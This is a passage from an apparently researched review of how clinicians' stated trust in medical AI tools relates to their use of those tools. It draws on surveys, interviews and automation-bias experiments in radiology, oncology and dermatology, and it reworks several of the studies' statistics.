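| Technical questions about radiotherapy | 24 (15%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

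The figure for technical questions is probably lower than the others, but it is uncertain because only 24 people had asked any (the interval runs from about 47% to 82%). It may be lower because the answers were worse. Konnerth and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT answered only 63% to 75% of technical radiotherapy questions accurately. If so, users judged the tool by how well it did each task, and its success with e-mails did not make them equally satisfied with its answers about radiation.

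Respondents' plans for using ChatGPT also differed from their views on its clinical role. Of the 159, 92 intended to use it more in their daily work, but only 59 welcomed its deeper integration into clinical decisions, so at least 33 planned to use it more without welcoming that integration. At least 18 of the 59 used ChatGPT less than several times a week, since only 41 respondents used it that often or more.

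Respondents with 6 to 10 years in radiotherapy were the most likely to plan further use (72%), but they were also among the most worried about privacy and misinformation. Those with more than 15 years of experience were more guarded, and 35% planned further use.

American physicians seem to make a similar distinction. *Physician Perspectives on Large Language Models in Health Care* covers 306 physicians at two academic medical centres in mid-2024. Of these, 197 reported using language models, but only eight recommended them to patients. Fear of legal consequences may explain part of this caution. At the centre that gave its staff an official language model, 49% were highly concerned about liability, compared with 67% at the centre that did not. The official model is only one possible reason for this difference, because the centres may differ in many other ways.

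### Surveys that measured use but did not test the link

Other surveys report high use and favourable attitudes among the same people, but this alone does not show that the two are linked. For *Turkish medical oncologists’ perspectives on integrating artificial intelligence*, Erdat and Çay Şenler (2025) surveyed 147 oncologists in autumn 2024, about 11% of those practising in Türkiye. They found that 77.5% had used AI, mainly language models, and 9.5% had any formal education in it. Most supported using AI for estimating prognosis, research and decision support. But Erdat and Çay Şenler did not compare users with non-users, so the non-users may have been just as supportive. A comparison would also have been weak, because 114 users and 33 non-users give about as much statistical power as two groups of 51, well short of the 75 per group in the Luxembourg example.

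A newer Turkish survey, *The impact of digital health technology use on oncology-specific clinical guideline adherence* (Hannarici and Turhan, 2026), did look for predictors of how 94 medical oncologists perceived AI, though not of their trust in a specific tool. Of these oncologists, 65% frequently used digital health technology, and 32% said that making decisions would be harder without AI. In an analysis of several factors together, the only independent predictor was the oncologists' outlook on the future. This is not very informative, since someone who expects good things of AI will usually also have a good opinion of it. It does suggest that general optimism matters, and optimism could lead people both to use chatbots and to say that they trust clinical tools.

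In *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich and 200 professionals, about half of them physicians, between March 2024 and February 2025. Of the professionals, 69.5% had used a language model, compared with 18.2% of the patients. The professionals were also more optimistic. For example, 32% of professionals and 16.5% of patients thought that AI gives patients all the information they need for a treatment decision.

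The group that used chatbots more was also more optimistic, but the two groups differed in much more than chatbot use. The professionals had a median age of 40.5 and the patients 64, and the patients were facing cancer treatment. The researchers recruited patients in the clinic, where 91% of those invited took part, while the professionals followed a link sent by e-mail or posted on social media, which people who like technology were probably more likely to click.

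The professionals also overestimated how far patients' trust would shift toward AI. Only 46% expected patients to keep trusting doctors more than AI, whereas 66% of patients said they would. One possible reason is that people who find chatbots useful assume others will come to rely on them too. Professionals who use language models every day may be poor judges of how much their patients, or colleagues who use the models less, trust AI.

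Moser and colleagues measured how good respondents considered themselves with technology, which most surveys of clinicians leave out. Among patients, greater confidence with technology went with more interest in using a language model (odds ratio 1.40, interval 1.15 to 1.70), after adjustment for age, gender, education and interest in sharing treatment decisions. If the same is true of clinicians, confidence with technology could explain both daily chatbot use and trust in clinical tools. The researchers ran this analysis only for patients. Among the 200 professionals, 171 considered themselves good with technology, so the comparison group would have been only 29 people.

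## The view that trust depends on the tool and the setting more than on the clinician

On a fourth view, trust depends more on the tool and the setting than on the clinician's familiarity with AI, years of practice or chatbot use. A radiologist may rely on a lung-nodule detector every morning but ignore the software that flags bleeding in the brain. If a survey asks that radiologist "Do you trust AI?", the answer has to average two opposite opinions, so it doesn't describe the radiologist's trust in either tool. It would be better to ask which AI the radiologist trusts, for which task, and who is responsible for its errors.

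Several earlier results fit this view. Radiologists' opinions of the AI they used differed widely from one tool to another, and radiotherapy staff were happier with ChatGPT's e-mails than with its technical answers. The links between trust and clinicians' personal traits were often weak, or changed direction from one survey to the next. The view also has practical appeal, because a hospital can buy a different product, test it on its own scans and settle who is liable, but it can't change its consultants' ages.

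### What radiologists say matters to them

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska and colleagues invited 23 radiologists and interviewed 18, seven of whom had helped to develop or test AI. Eleven described a positive attitude, five a mixed one, and two did not specify; none was plainly hostile. The positive radiologists tended to praise what AI might do in future, while those with mixed attitudes found today's tools overhyped or too narrow.

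| What the radiologists named as important | Number (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Time saved | 18 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 |
| The institution behind the tool | 16 |
| Human control of the final decision | 15 |
| Ease of use | 13 |
| Evidence of performance, such as published trials | 11 |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 |
| Clinicians' involvement in development | 10 |
| Transparency | 9 |

Everything in the table is a feature of the tool or the workplace. Accuracy included working equally well on different scanners. Three radiologists would accept some false alarms if they could dismiss them quickly and the software caught things a person might miss, such as a blood clot in the lung. Most of the radiologists preferred tools from universities or hospitals to those from companies, though two said a good reputation would only persuade them to try a tool, and its accuracy would decide whether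 they kept it. Two would refuse even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down, though this is about use more than trust.

The table can't show that the tool matters more than the person. The interviewers worked from a prepared list of topics, mostly about the software and its makers, which encouraged answers about those things. It is also easier for people to say what they like about a program than to notice that their age affects their opinion of it. Chupetlovska and colleagues collected age and experience on a separate form and deliberately didn't link it to the interviews, so nobody can check whether the senior radiologists were warier.

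Comments from Swedish breast radiologists also support this view. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 respondents would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain and four had little trust. One respondent trusted AI on easy cases but less when the breast tissue was hard to assess. Another said that trust depended entirely on the system and that "Only a few are good enough." Some of the uncertain respondents may have wanted to know which system the question meant.

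### How a repeated error affects trust

A tool's typical mistakes may matter as much as its overall accuracy. In *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) report a May 2024 survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in the United States, which 162 of 2,264 members answered. Ninety used AI-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Lack of trust was a barrier to adoption for 63.3%, compared with 71.5% for cost and 62.0% for software integration.

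About 76% of respondents named scars from earlier surgery as a leading source of the software's false alarms, and 69% named benign calcifications (harmless calcium deposits). A scar can pull the surrounding tissue out of shape, much as a cancer can. The radiologist knows from the records that the patient had surgery and that the scar looked the same last year. Software that examines only the current images may mark the scar at every screening, and the radiologist has to dismiss it each time.

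Such an error could damage trust in the whole program, or only in its marks on scars. A radiologist who has learned the pattern can discount those marks and still look carefully at the others, which is calibrated trust. About 62% of radiologists named calcifications among the things the software detects best, even though benign ones were a leading source of false alarms. This suggests that many radiologists trust the software to find calcifications but not to judge which ones matter.

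Nenow and colleagues did not test whether people who named these errors trusted AI less. Judging from the percentages, about 137 people answered the question about false alarms, so at least 47 of them weren't using the software at the time. Those people may have been reporting its reputation or their memory of an older version. Respondents who cited "lack of trust" may equally have been describing their colleagues.

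*Beyond Algorithm Performance* (Obuchowicz, Minkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust scores among 142 physicians who used AI-assisted radiography. Those who reported errors by the AI had an average trust score of 2.37, compared with 2.91 for the rest (p = 0.009). The gap is about half a standard deviation, so the groups overlap a lot. Errors may have lowered trust, but sceptical physicians may also check more and so find more errors.

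Studies that followed clinicians' reactions support the first explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw mistakes, even though the system was performing as well as expected. A tool that is right 95% of the time is wrong on one scan in 20, so a busy radiologist could see several errors a day even when the tool performs as its maker promised.

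### The same clinicians with different patients

If trust depends on the setting, the same person should trust AI more in some cases than in others. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* tested this outside radiology and oncology. Between February and April 2025, 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, including physicians, nurses and pharmacists, said how much they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

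| Patient | Clinicians who trusted AI (of 57) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 | 47% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 25 | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 | 44% |

The same 57 people answered all four questions, so differences in age, training or general attitude can't explain the drop in trust. At least 18 of them must have trusted AI for the stable patient but not for the one in intensive care. Trust was significantly higher for the stable patient than in each of the other three cases (p < 0.001), which did not differ from one another. In interviews, clinicians said they worked through the reasoning themselves before acting on AI advice, which matters most when a mistake could be fatal.

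The questions were about hypothetical patients and did not name a particular tool. Asking four similar questions in a row may also have encouraged people to give different answers. In a smaller exercise in the same study, however, five clinicians worked through a case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and antibiotics, which standard protocols already cover, but more open to it for harder decisions later on. So trust may fall as patients get sicker but rise as decisions get harder, even though sicker patients often require harder decisions.

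The one experiment that included a cancer scenario found no significant effect of setting on trust. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three stories, about intensive care, emergency triage or a cancer treatment. Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness averaged 3.11, 3.21 and 3.33 out of 5, and the story accounted for about 1% of the variation (p = 0.68).

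With 21 to 24 people per story, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 13% or more. The stories were also alike in that the AI always departed from the guidelines or from a clinician's opinion. None resembled the case of the stable ward patient, the only one whose result stood out in Atlanta.

### Who answers for errors, and who has checked the tool

A doctor who will take the blame for a tool's mistakes has a good reason to be careful with it. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best older evidence on responsibility. Between November 2022 and July 2023, the researchers mailed a paper questionnaire with a $25 gift card to a random sample of US oncologists, and 204 (52.7%) completed it.

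Most respondents (90.7%) said AI developers should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI, while 47.1% also held physicians responsible and 43.1% hospitals. About 81% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, and 56% thought so for diagnosis. Although 76.5% felt that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. The paper also reports that 103 of the 156 respondents who felt this duty were confident, which is impossible because only 57 of all 204 respondents were. The 103 are probably those who were not confident.

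If an approved AI model chose a different treatment from their own, 37% of respondents would present both options and let the patient decide, which was the most common answer. This seems inconsistent with another result, that only 23% thought patients needed to be able to explain such a model.

Later surveys give a different picture of liability, though they asked different people in different ways. Of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, nine would take full responsibility for an AI-related error, four would hold the developer responsible and four were unsure. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025) surveyed 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists in 2024 and found that 51% wanted doctors, AI companies and hospitals to share responsibility in some combination. Oncologists in Luxembourg expected to be legally responsible themselves. These answers may not conflict, because doctors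 can believe that the developer should be liable and still expect to be held liable themselves.

Without training, clinicians' confidence in spotting bias seems to have changed little. At MD Anderson in 2025, respondents with no AI training were about as likely to feel able to judge a data set as US oncologists were two years earlier.

Doctors who can't judge the data themselves need someone else to check the tool. External validation tests it on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and prospective validation tests it on new patients as they arrive. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents in Toronto. They found that 78% considered external validation crucial and 74% said the same of prospective validation. Some of the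 Swedish radiologists went further and wanted proof that the tool worked on the mammography machine at their own site.

Clinicians also check tools informally. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a tool that sorts chest X-rays, found that doctors gained confidence when it agreed with their own reading or the radiologist's report. Agreement with the radiologist is much stronger evidence that the tool is accurate than agreement with the doctor's own reading. The tool is most useful when the doctor is wrong, but its correct answer then looks like a mistake to the doctor.

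### Whether explanations raise trust

Clinicians consistently say they want to know how an AI system reaches its answers. In Hantel's survey, 84.8% of oncologists said that oncologists must be able to explain treatment models. When Gotta and colleagues asked German physicians what would most influence their trust in radiology AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% clear liability and 11.7% data protection. The published answers did not include accuracy, which 17 of the 18 interviewed radiologists named, so the German result shows only that more physicians chose transparency than any other listed option.

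The Toronto survey suggests this wish for explanations may not be firm. Of its 46 respondents, 42 said explainability was necessary for trust, yet most also said an unexplained model could enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. They may be willing to use a tool they don't fully trust, or they may want explanations partly as a substitute for evidence of accuracy, and so want them less once they have that evidence. Several of the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich compared AI to an MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to notice when something goes wrong, without knowing every detail.

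Explaining an AI's output to users has had mixed effects on their trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counted 33 assessments of trust or confidence. Explanations raised it in 24, had mixed effects in seven and had no significant effect in one. In the remaining study, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found a clear benefit in only four of seven imaging studies. In the breast-image experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, more explanation did not always raise trust.

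Some of the positive results are weaker than they look, because the researchers asked people whether explanations had increased their trust. In one study of pathologists that the earlier review describes, 70% said yes, but that question again partly measures how much people want explanations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* provides a better comparison. Ten UK radiologists used a simulated AI system to help judge how far lung cancers had spread, and they were more willing to adopt it with any of three kinds of explanation than with none. But the sample was small, and willingness to adopt a simulated system is not the same as trust in a real product.

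The mixed results make more sense if good explanations help people see how well a tool works. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, explanations often raised trust in highly accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. Lower trust in an error-prone tool is then a good outcome, and averaging results across good and bad tools would hide the effect. This pattern did not always hold, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that persuasive heat maps, which colour the areas a model relied on, can hide the model's failures.

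### How much the tool and the person each explain

Supporters of the other views can fairly reply that if personal traits matter little, surveys should be able to show it by reporting how much of the variation in trust comes from the tool and how much from the clinician. To measure this, researchers would have many clinicians each rate several tools on several kinds of case. None of the surveys of oncologists or radiologists discussed so far reports such a breakdown.

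Obuchowicz and colleagues found that willingness to recommend an AI tool correlated strongly with trust in it (0.70) and with its perceived usefulness (0.71), but only weakly with earlier experience with AI (0.25). These correlations can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the person, because willingness, trust and perceived usefulness are all the same person's opinions of the same tool.

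*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) comes closest to separating the clinician's influence on trust from that of the tool and setting. In the study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each rated AI advice on 21 invented patients. Together, the measured factors, which included whether the advice was right, how hard the case seemed and how keen the participant was to use AI, explained 17.6% of the variation in trust. Adding unmeasured differences between participants and between cases raised this to 50%. The published figure combines participants and cases, so the extra 32 points could come mainly from either.

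On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted wrong advice 0.77 points less than right advice, and they trusted advice 0.47 points less on cases that seemed harder. Trust rose by 0.39 points with each step on a five-point scale of wanting to use AI, so the keenest and most reluctant participants would differ by about 1.6 points, twice the gap between right and wrong advice. Having more than 10 years of experience made almost no difference to average trust (0.01 points, interval −0.57 to 0.58), but an exploratory analysis suggested that experienced participants distinguished more sharply between right and wrong advice.

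The Atlanta study did not report a division either, but its published results contain enough information to work one out. Count each answer as 1 if the clinician trusted AI for that patient and 0 if not. The researchers tested the differences between patients with a statistic called Cochran's Q:

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum C_j^2 - T^2\right)}{kT - \sum R_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of patient types (4), $C_j$ is the number of clinicians who trusted AI for each type (43, 27, 25 and 25), and $T$ is their total, 120. $R_i$ is the number of patient types for which clinician $i$ trusted AI. It is the only unpublished quantity. Since $Q$ was 30.40, $\sum R_i^2$ must be 390, and the variation in the 228 answers divides as follows:

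| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between clinicians | 34.3 | 60% |
| Type of patient | 4.0 | 7% |
| Everything else | 18.5 | 33% |

"Everything else" covers chance and individual exceptions, such as a nurse who trusts AI only in the emergency department. Each clinician gave only four answers, so they would differ somewhat by chance. After a standard correction for this, differences between clinicians account for about half of the variation and the type of patient for about 8%. This study shows most clearly that trust changes with the case, but trust varied much more from one clinician to another.

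This weakens the claim that the person matters little, but it doesn't support the usual personal explanations. Clinicians who had used AI at work were no more likely to trust it for stable patients than those who had not (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.23 to 2.69), though a sample of 57 could easily miss a moderate difference. Prior use doesn't obviously explain why some clinicians in Atlanta were more trusting than others, and some of the difference may just be how readily people tick "somewhat trust".

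The 8% also does not measure how much the tool matters, because the Atlanta questions varied the patient and never the software. Comparing an excellent detector with a poor one would probably give the tool a much larger share. Researchers already have methods that could test this. von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, had German radiologists choose between imaginary tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, published a plan for an experiment that varies the clinical risk and the amount of information about the AI. If the same people also rated their trust in each version, either design could show how much the tool and the person each contribute.

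Trust may also depend on the combination of clinician, tool and setting. In Toronto, 86% of the senior radiologists were concerned about bias in a model's training data, compared with 45% of the residents. Better evidence about the data might therefore increase the seniors' trust in a tool but make little difference to the residents' trust in the same tool.

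## Whether stated trust matches what clinicians do with AI advice

Surveys record what clinicians say about AI, but patient safety depends on which AI advice they follow. A radiologist who reports little trust in AI may still miss a tumour because the software didn't mark it, and one who reports high trust may overrule most of its suggestions. To find out how often either happens, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known diagnoses, include some wrong AI advice, and compare the clinicians' decisions with their stated trust.

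### The breast-image experiment

Rezaeian and colleagues, at Stevens Institute of Technology in the United States, recorded both trust and decisions in their experiment with 28 clinicians, about 65% of whom had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in one round without AI and four with it. Everyone saw the four AI displays in the same order, and each display added something to the one before.

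Participants rated their trust after every suggestion. When they agreed with the AI, the researchers counted its answer as theirs.

| What the clinician saw | Average trust (five-point scale) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's diagnosis alone | 3.03 | 74% |
| Also the probability of each diagnosis | 2.98 | 74% |
| Also the location of the suspected tumour | 3.09 | 66% |
| Also how certain the AI was about each part of that location | 2.89 | 67% |

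Participants' trust in AI had averaged about 2.1 beforehand, so nearly all of the rise came with the simplest display. None of the added explanations raised trust significantly further. Diagnoses were more accurate with every display than without AI, but accuracy fell by about seven points once the AI marked a location.

If the AI was right on 81% of these images, as it was in its own tests, a clinician who accepted every suggestion would have scored above the group's average whichever display was used. In that case, the clinicians must have rejected correct suggestions more often than they corrected wrong ones.

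The experiment had no control group, so nobody worked through five rounds without AI or saw the displays in another order. Tiredness or harder images in the later rounds could also have lowered accuracy. The rise in trust is just as uncertain, because the wording of the trust question also changed. The experiment included only five oncologists, so it provides almost no evidence about oncologists as a group.

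### Did familiarity really vary?

Rezaeian and colleagues found that men, older clinicians and more experienced clinicians rated themselves as more familiar with AI. Trust, agreement and diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by gender, age or experience. If this is right, the differences in familiarity that surveys find have little to do with how people use the advice.

The familiarity result looks too strong, however. The researchers tested it with a chi-square statistic, which grows as the answers of two groups move apart, and for gender it was 24.8. Cramér's V converts that figure into a strength between 0 (no link) and 1 (a perfect link):

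$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{24.8}{28}} \approx 0.94$$

A Cramér's V of 0.94 would mean that almost no man gave the same familiarity rating as any woman. A more likely explanation is that the analysis counted each person four times, once for every round with AI. That would make $n$ 112 and V about 0.47. Counting every answer four times multiplies the chi-square by four, so the true figure for 28 people would be 6.2, with a p-value of about 0.18. The p-value for the link between familiarity and experience would rise in the same way, from 0.02 to about 0.8.

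A second paper on the same 28 people, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), supports this suspicion. Participants rated once, before the experiment, how useful AI would be in their job. The published p-value for the link between that rating and experience is 0.004, which matches an analysis with 112 rows of data, four per person. With one row per person, the p-value would be about 0.43. So the experiment offers little evidence that familiarity varied with gender or experience, and a sample of 28 could have missed real differences in trust.

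### Confidence scores and over-reliance

The same paper examines the probability score that the AI gave its own answer. According to its abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. But in the results, scores of 90% or more raised trust by only 0.10 points compared with no score (p = 0.17). Lower scores had a clearer effect, reducing trust by 0.16 points (p = 0.02) and agreement by 0.19 (p = 0.005). This response is sensible if the AI is wrong more often when its score is low.

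The evidence for over-reliance is that diagnostic accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020). It fell by 8.7 points with low scores, but the p-value was 0.675. It is odd that the larger fall has much weaker support, since the comparisons for high and low scores are about equally precise for trust and agreement. This is probably a misprint, because swapping either the two falls or the two p-values would make the figures consistent. The clear fall in accuracy may therefore have occurred with either high or low scores, and it would suggest over-reliance only if it occurred with high scores.

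Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis*, added interviews with 11 of the 28 clinicians. The best predictors of trust were how accurate participants thought the AI was and how much information they felt they had. Adding explanations did not significantly improve trust or performance.

Perceived accuracy is an unreliable basis for trust. Participants rated the same AI system as less accurate when it showed probabilities than when it gave only a diagnosis.

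### What happens when the AI is wrong

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants chest X-rays with AI diagnoses, half of which were deliberately wrong. The diagnoses came with one of eight kinds of explanation, such as a heat map or a chatbot, or with none. Across all these conditions, 50% of the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

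Participants gave their highest rating to the explanation that combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report. Even with this explanation, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

These figures are a poor guide to how radiologists use AI advice. Only about four of the 33 participants were radiologists, 15% were medical students, and 63% said they had no experience of AI-based diagnosis. The participants also never diagnosed the X-rays without AI, so they may have made some of the same errors without its advice.

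In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. It studied how wrong suggestions affect a reader's choice of BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

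Two newer experiments also compared readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, where six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

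| Experiment | What the figures show | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 mammograms | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Brain scans | Scans rated as unremarkable without AI, then with an AI false alarm | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Milan mammograms | Wrong advice followed when it appeared before the reader's own decision | 42% | 37% | 30% |

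Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in all three experiments. The Milan gap is weak evidence because it amounts to seven readings out of 60, with only two readers in each group. The 2023 gap is much larger, but even the most experienced radiologists in that experiment lost 37 percentage points.

Experience may help less when the AI misses something. The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that in the 2023 experiment, readers of all experience levels were equally susceptible to advice that wrongly downgraded a finding. The brain-scan figures, which showed no effect on the most experienced readers, cover only false alarms.

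### Wrong advice from a real product

The 2023 experiment used simulated suggestions, and far more of them were wrong than a hospital would accept from a product. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used commercial software and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with AI six weeks later.

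The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. This 32-point drop is close to the 37-point drop among the most experienced radiologists in 2023, so the 2023 result now has support from a test of a real tool, at least for missed cancers.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 cases that the software had wrongly flagged when reading alone, and 39% with AI. The software's mistaken marks may have been easy to dismiss, or they may have drawn attention away from other harmless spots that readers would have flagged themselves. Automation bias in this group mainly meant missing what the software had missed.

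The size of the drop applies only to this test. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of the 60, far more than in ordinary screening. Every reader also took the test without AI first, and nobody repeated it without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls it a pilot study.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes during the test. On cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47 times a second). Such a small change would be hard for anyone to notice in themselves.

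Radiologists seldom report such a change. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, four of the 65 remote radiologists said they looked less thoroughly than usual at a scan after the AI had found no bleeding. These were different radiologists reading a different kind of scan, so the results do not prove the other 61 wrong. But self-reports are poor evidence that AI leaves a radiologist's attention unchanged.

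### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

People can also doubt advice and still act on it. Choudhury and colleagues found that their participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong advice less than right advice but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The researchers point out that a doubtful recommendation may still sound plausible, save effort or be hard to check.

Something similar happened in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), where 20 radiology residents gave each breast image a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next. They saw risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in 4.3% of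 evaluations.

A survey asking these residents whether the AI had influenced their reading of the image might have found little effect. The AI would affect patients through the recommendation, such as a biopsy or a return to routine screening.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Other clinicians have the opposite problem. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited by e-mail through the German professional association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five images.

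| First judgement and AI advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point after they saw the AI's advice, to 65%. Always following the AI would have been right on 79% of the images. The dermatologists missed 1,245 chances to correct themselves and gave up a right answer because of wrong advice 82 times.

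The scoring method probably understates how much the AI influenced the dermatologists. An answer counted as correct only beyond a set point on the slider, so a dermatologist could move a long way toward the AI's rating and still be marked wrong. But on average they moved only about a tenth of the way to that rating.

Radiologists in routine practice can be just as reluctant. DOTmed, a trade news outlet, reported on a screening trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, in which software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Lunit made the software, and the British readers also used a Lunit product. The clinic called back 4.6% of women for more tests when only the AI flagged the mammogram, 14.2% when only one radiologist did, 38.6% when the AI and one radiologist did, and 57.2% when both radiologists did.

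Clinicians gave the AI's flag less weight than a colleague's. Whether this was a mistake depends on how many of the women had cancer. DOTmed reported that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, which suggests that the radiologists dismissed some good advice. But some AI-only flags may have marked old scars or other harmless findings.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ partly in when the clinician commits to an answer. The dermatologists gave theirs before they saw any advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane says that forming a reading first is the easiest protection against being swayed by the software.

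The Milan experiment, which Pesapane led, offers little support for the advice to read a case before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer came first, readers followed wrong recommendations in 36.1% of cases. When it came second, they changed a correct first reading to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9%. The difference of four cases out of 180 could easily be chance. A first reading is still useful because it shows afterwards what the AI changed.

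What clinicians know about the tool's errors may matter more. The 2023 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, whereas the dermatologists knew from the start that about one suggestion in five would be wrong. No experiment has tested the effect of this difference on its own, and the two groups also judged different kinds of images, mammograms and photographs of skin.

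Explanations also had mixed effects. In Milan, the share of wrong advice that readers followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw heat maps. Among Wagner and Schlippe's physicians, heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. One possible reason is that specialists could tell when a heat map highlighted the wrong place, while most of the physicians could not. The Milan readers also saw the heat maps only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

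### Who uses AI advice well

None of stated trust, experience or familiarity reliably predicts who will use AI advice well. Stated trust predicts how much advice clinicians take better than it predicts how well they choose which advice to take. Küper and colleagues asked the dermatologists how much they trusted the system they had used. Those who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

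Stated trust was weakly linked to how dermatologists used AI advice. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in accepting right advice and 21% of the variation in resisting wrong advice. Their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the published figures are probably correlation coefficients, which must be squared to give the share of variation explained. Dermatologists with the same stated trust could therefore treat advice very differently.

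Clinicians can lose trust in a tool even when it helps them. Rainey and colleagues found that radiographers lost trust in a poor AI tool, yet its feedback made them more accurate. Accuracy did not improve when the AI was wrong or when students judged X-rays that showed an injury.

Experience protects some readers from wrong advice, but it doesn't predict who gains most from AI overall. The largest test, published in 2024, compared the readings of 140 radiologists with and without AI on 324 patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how much closer to the truth the estimates were with AI.

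The effect of AI varied widely among radiologists. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, when errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The researchers tried to predict each radiologist's gain from years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for those predicted to gain less. The predictions therefore failed to identify who would benefit more, although the intervals of about 0.3 points either way are wide enough to allow for modest differences.

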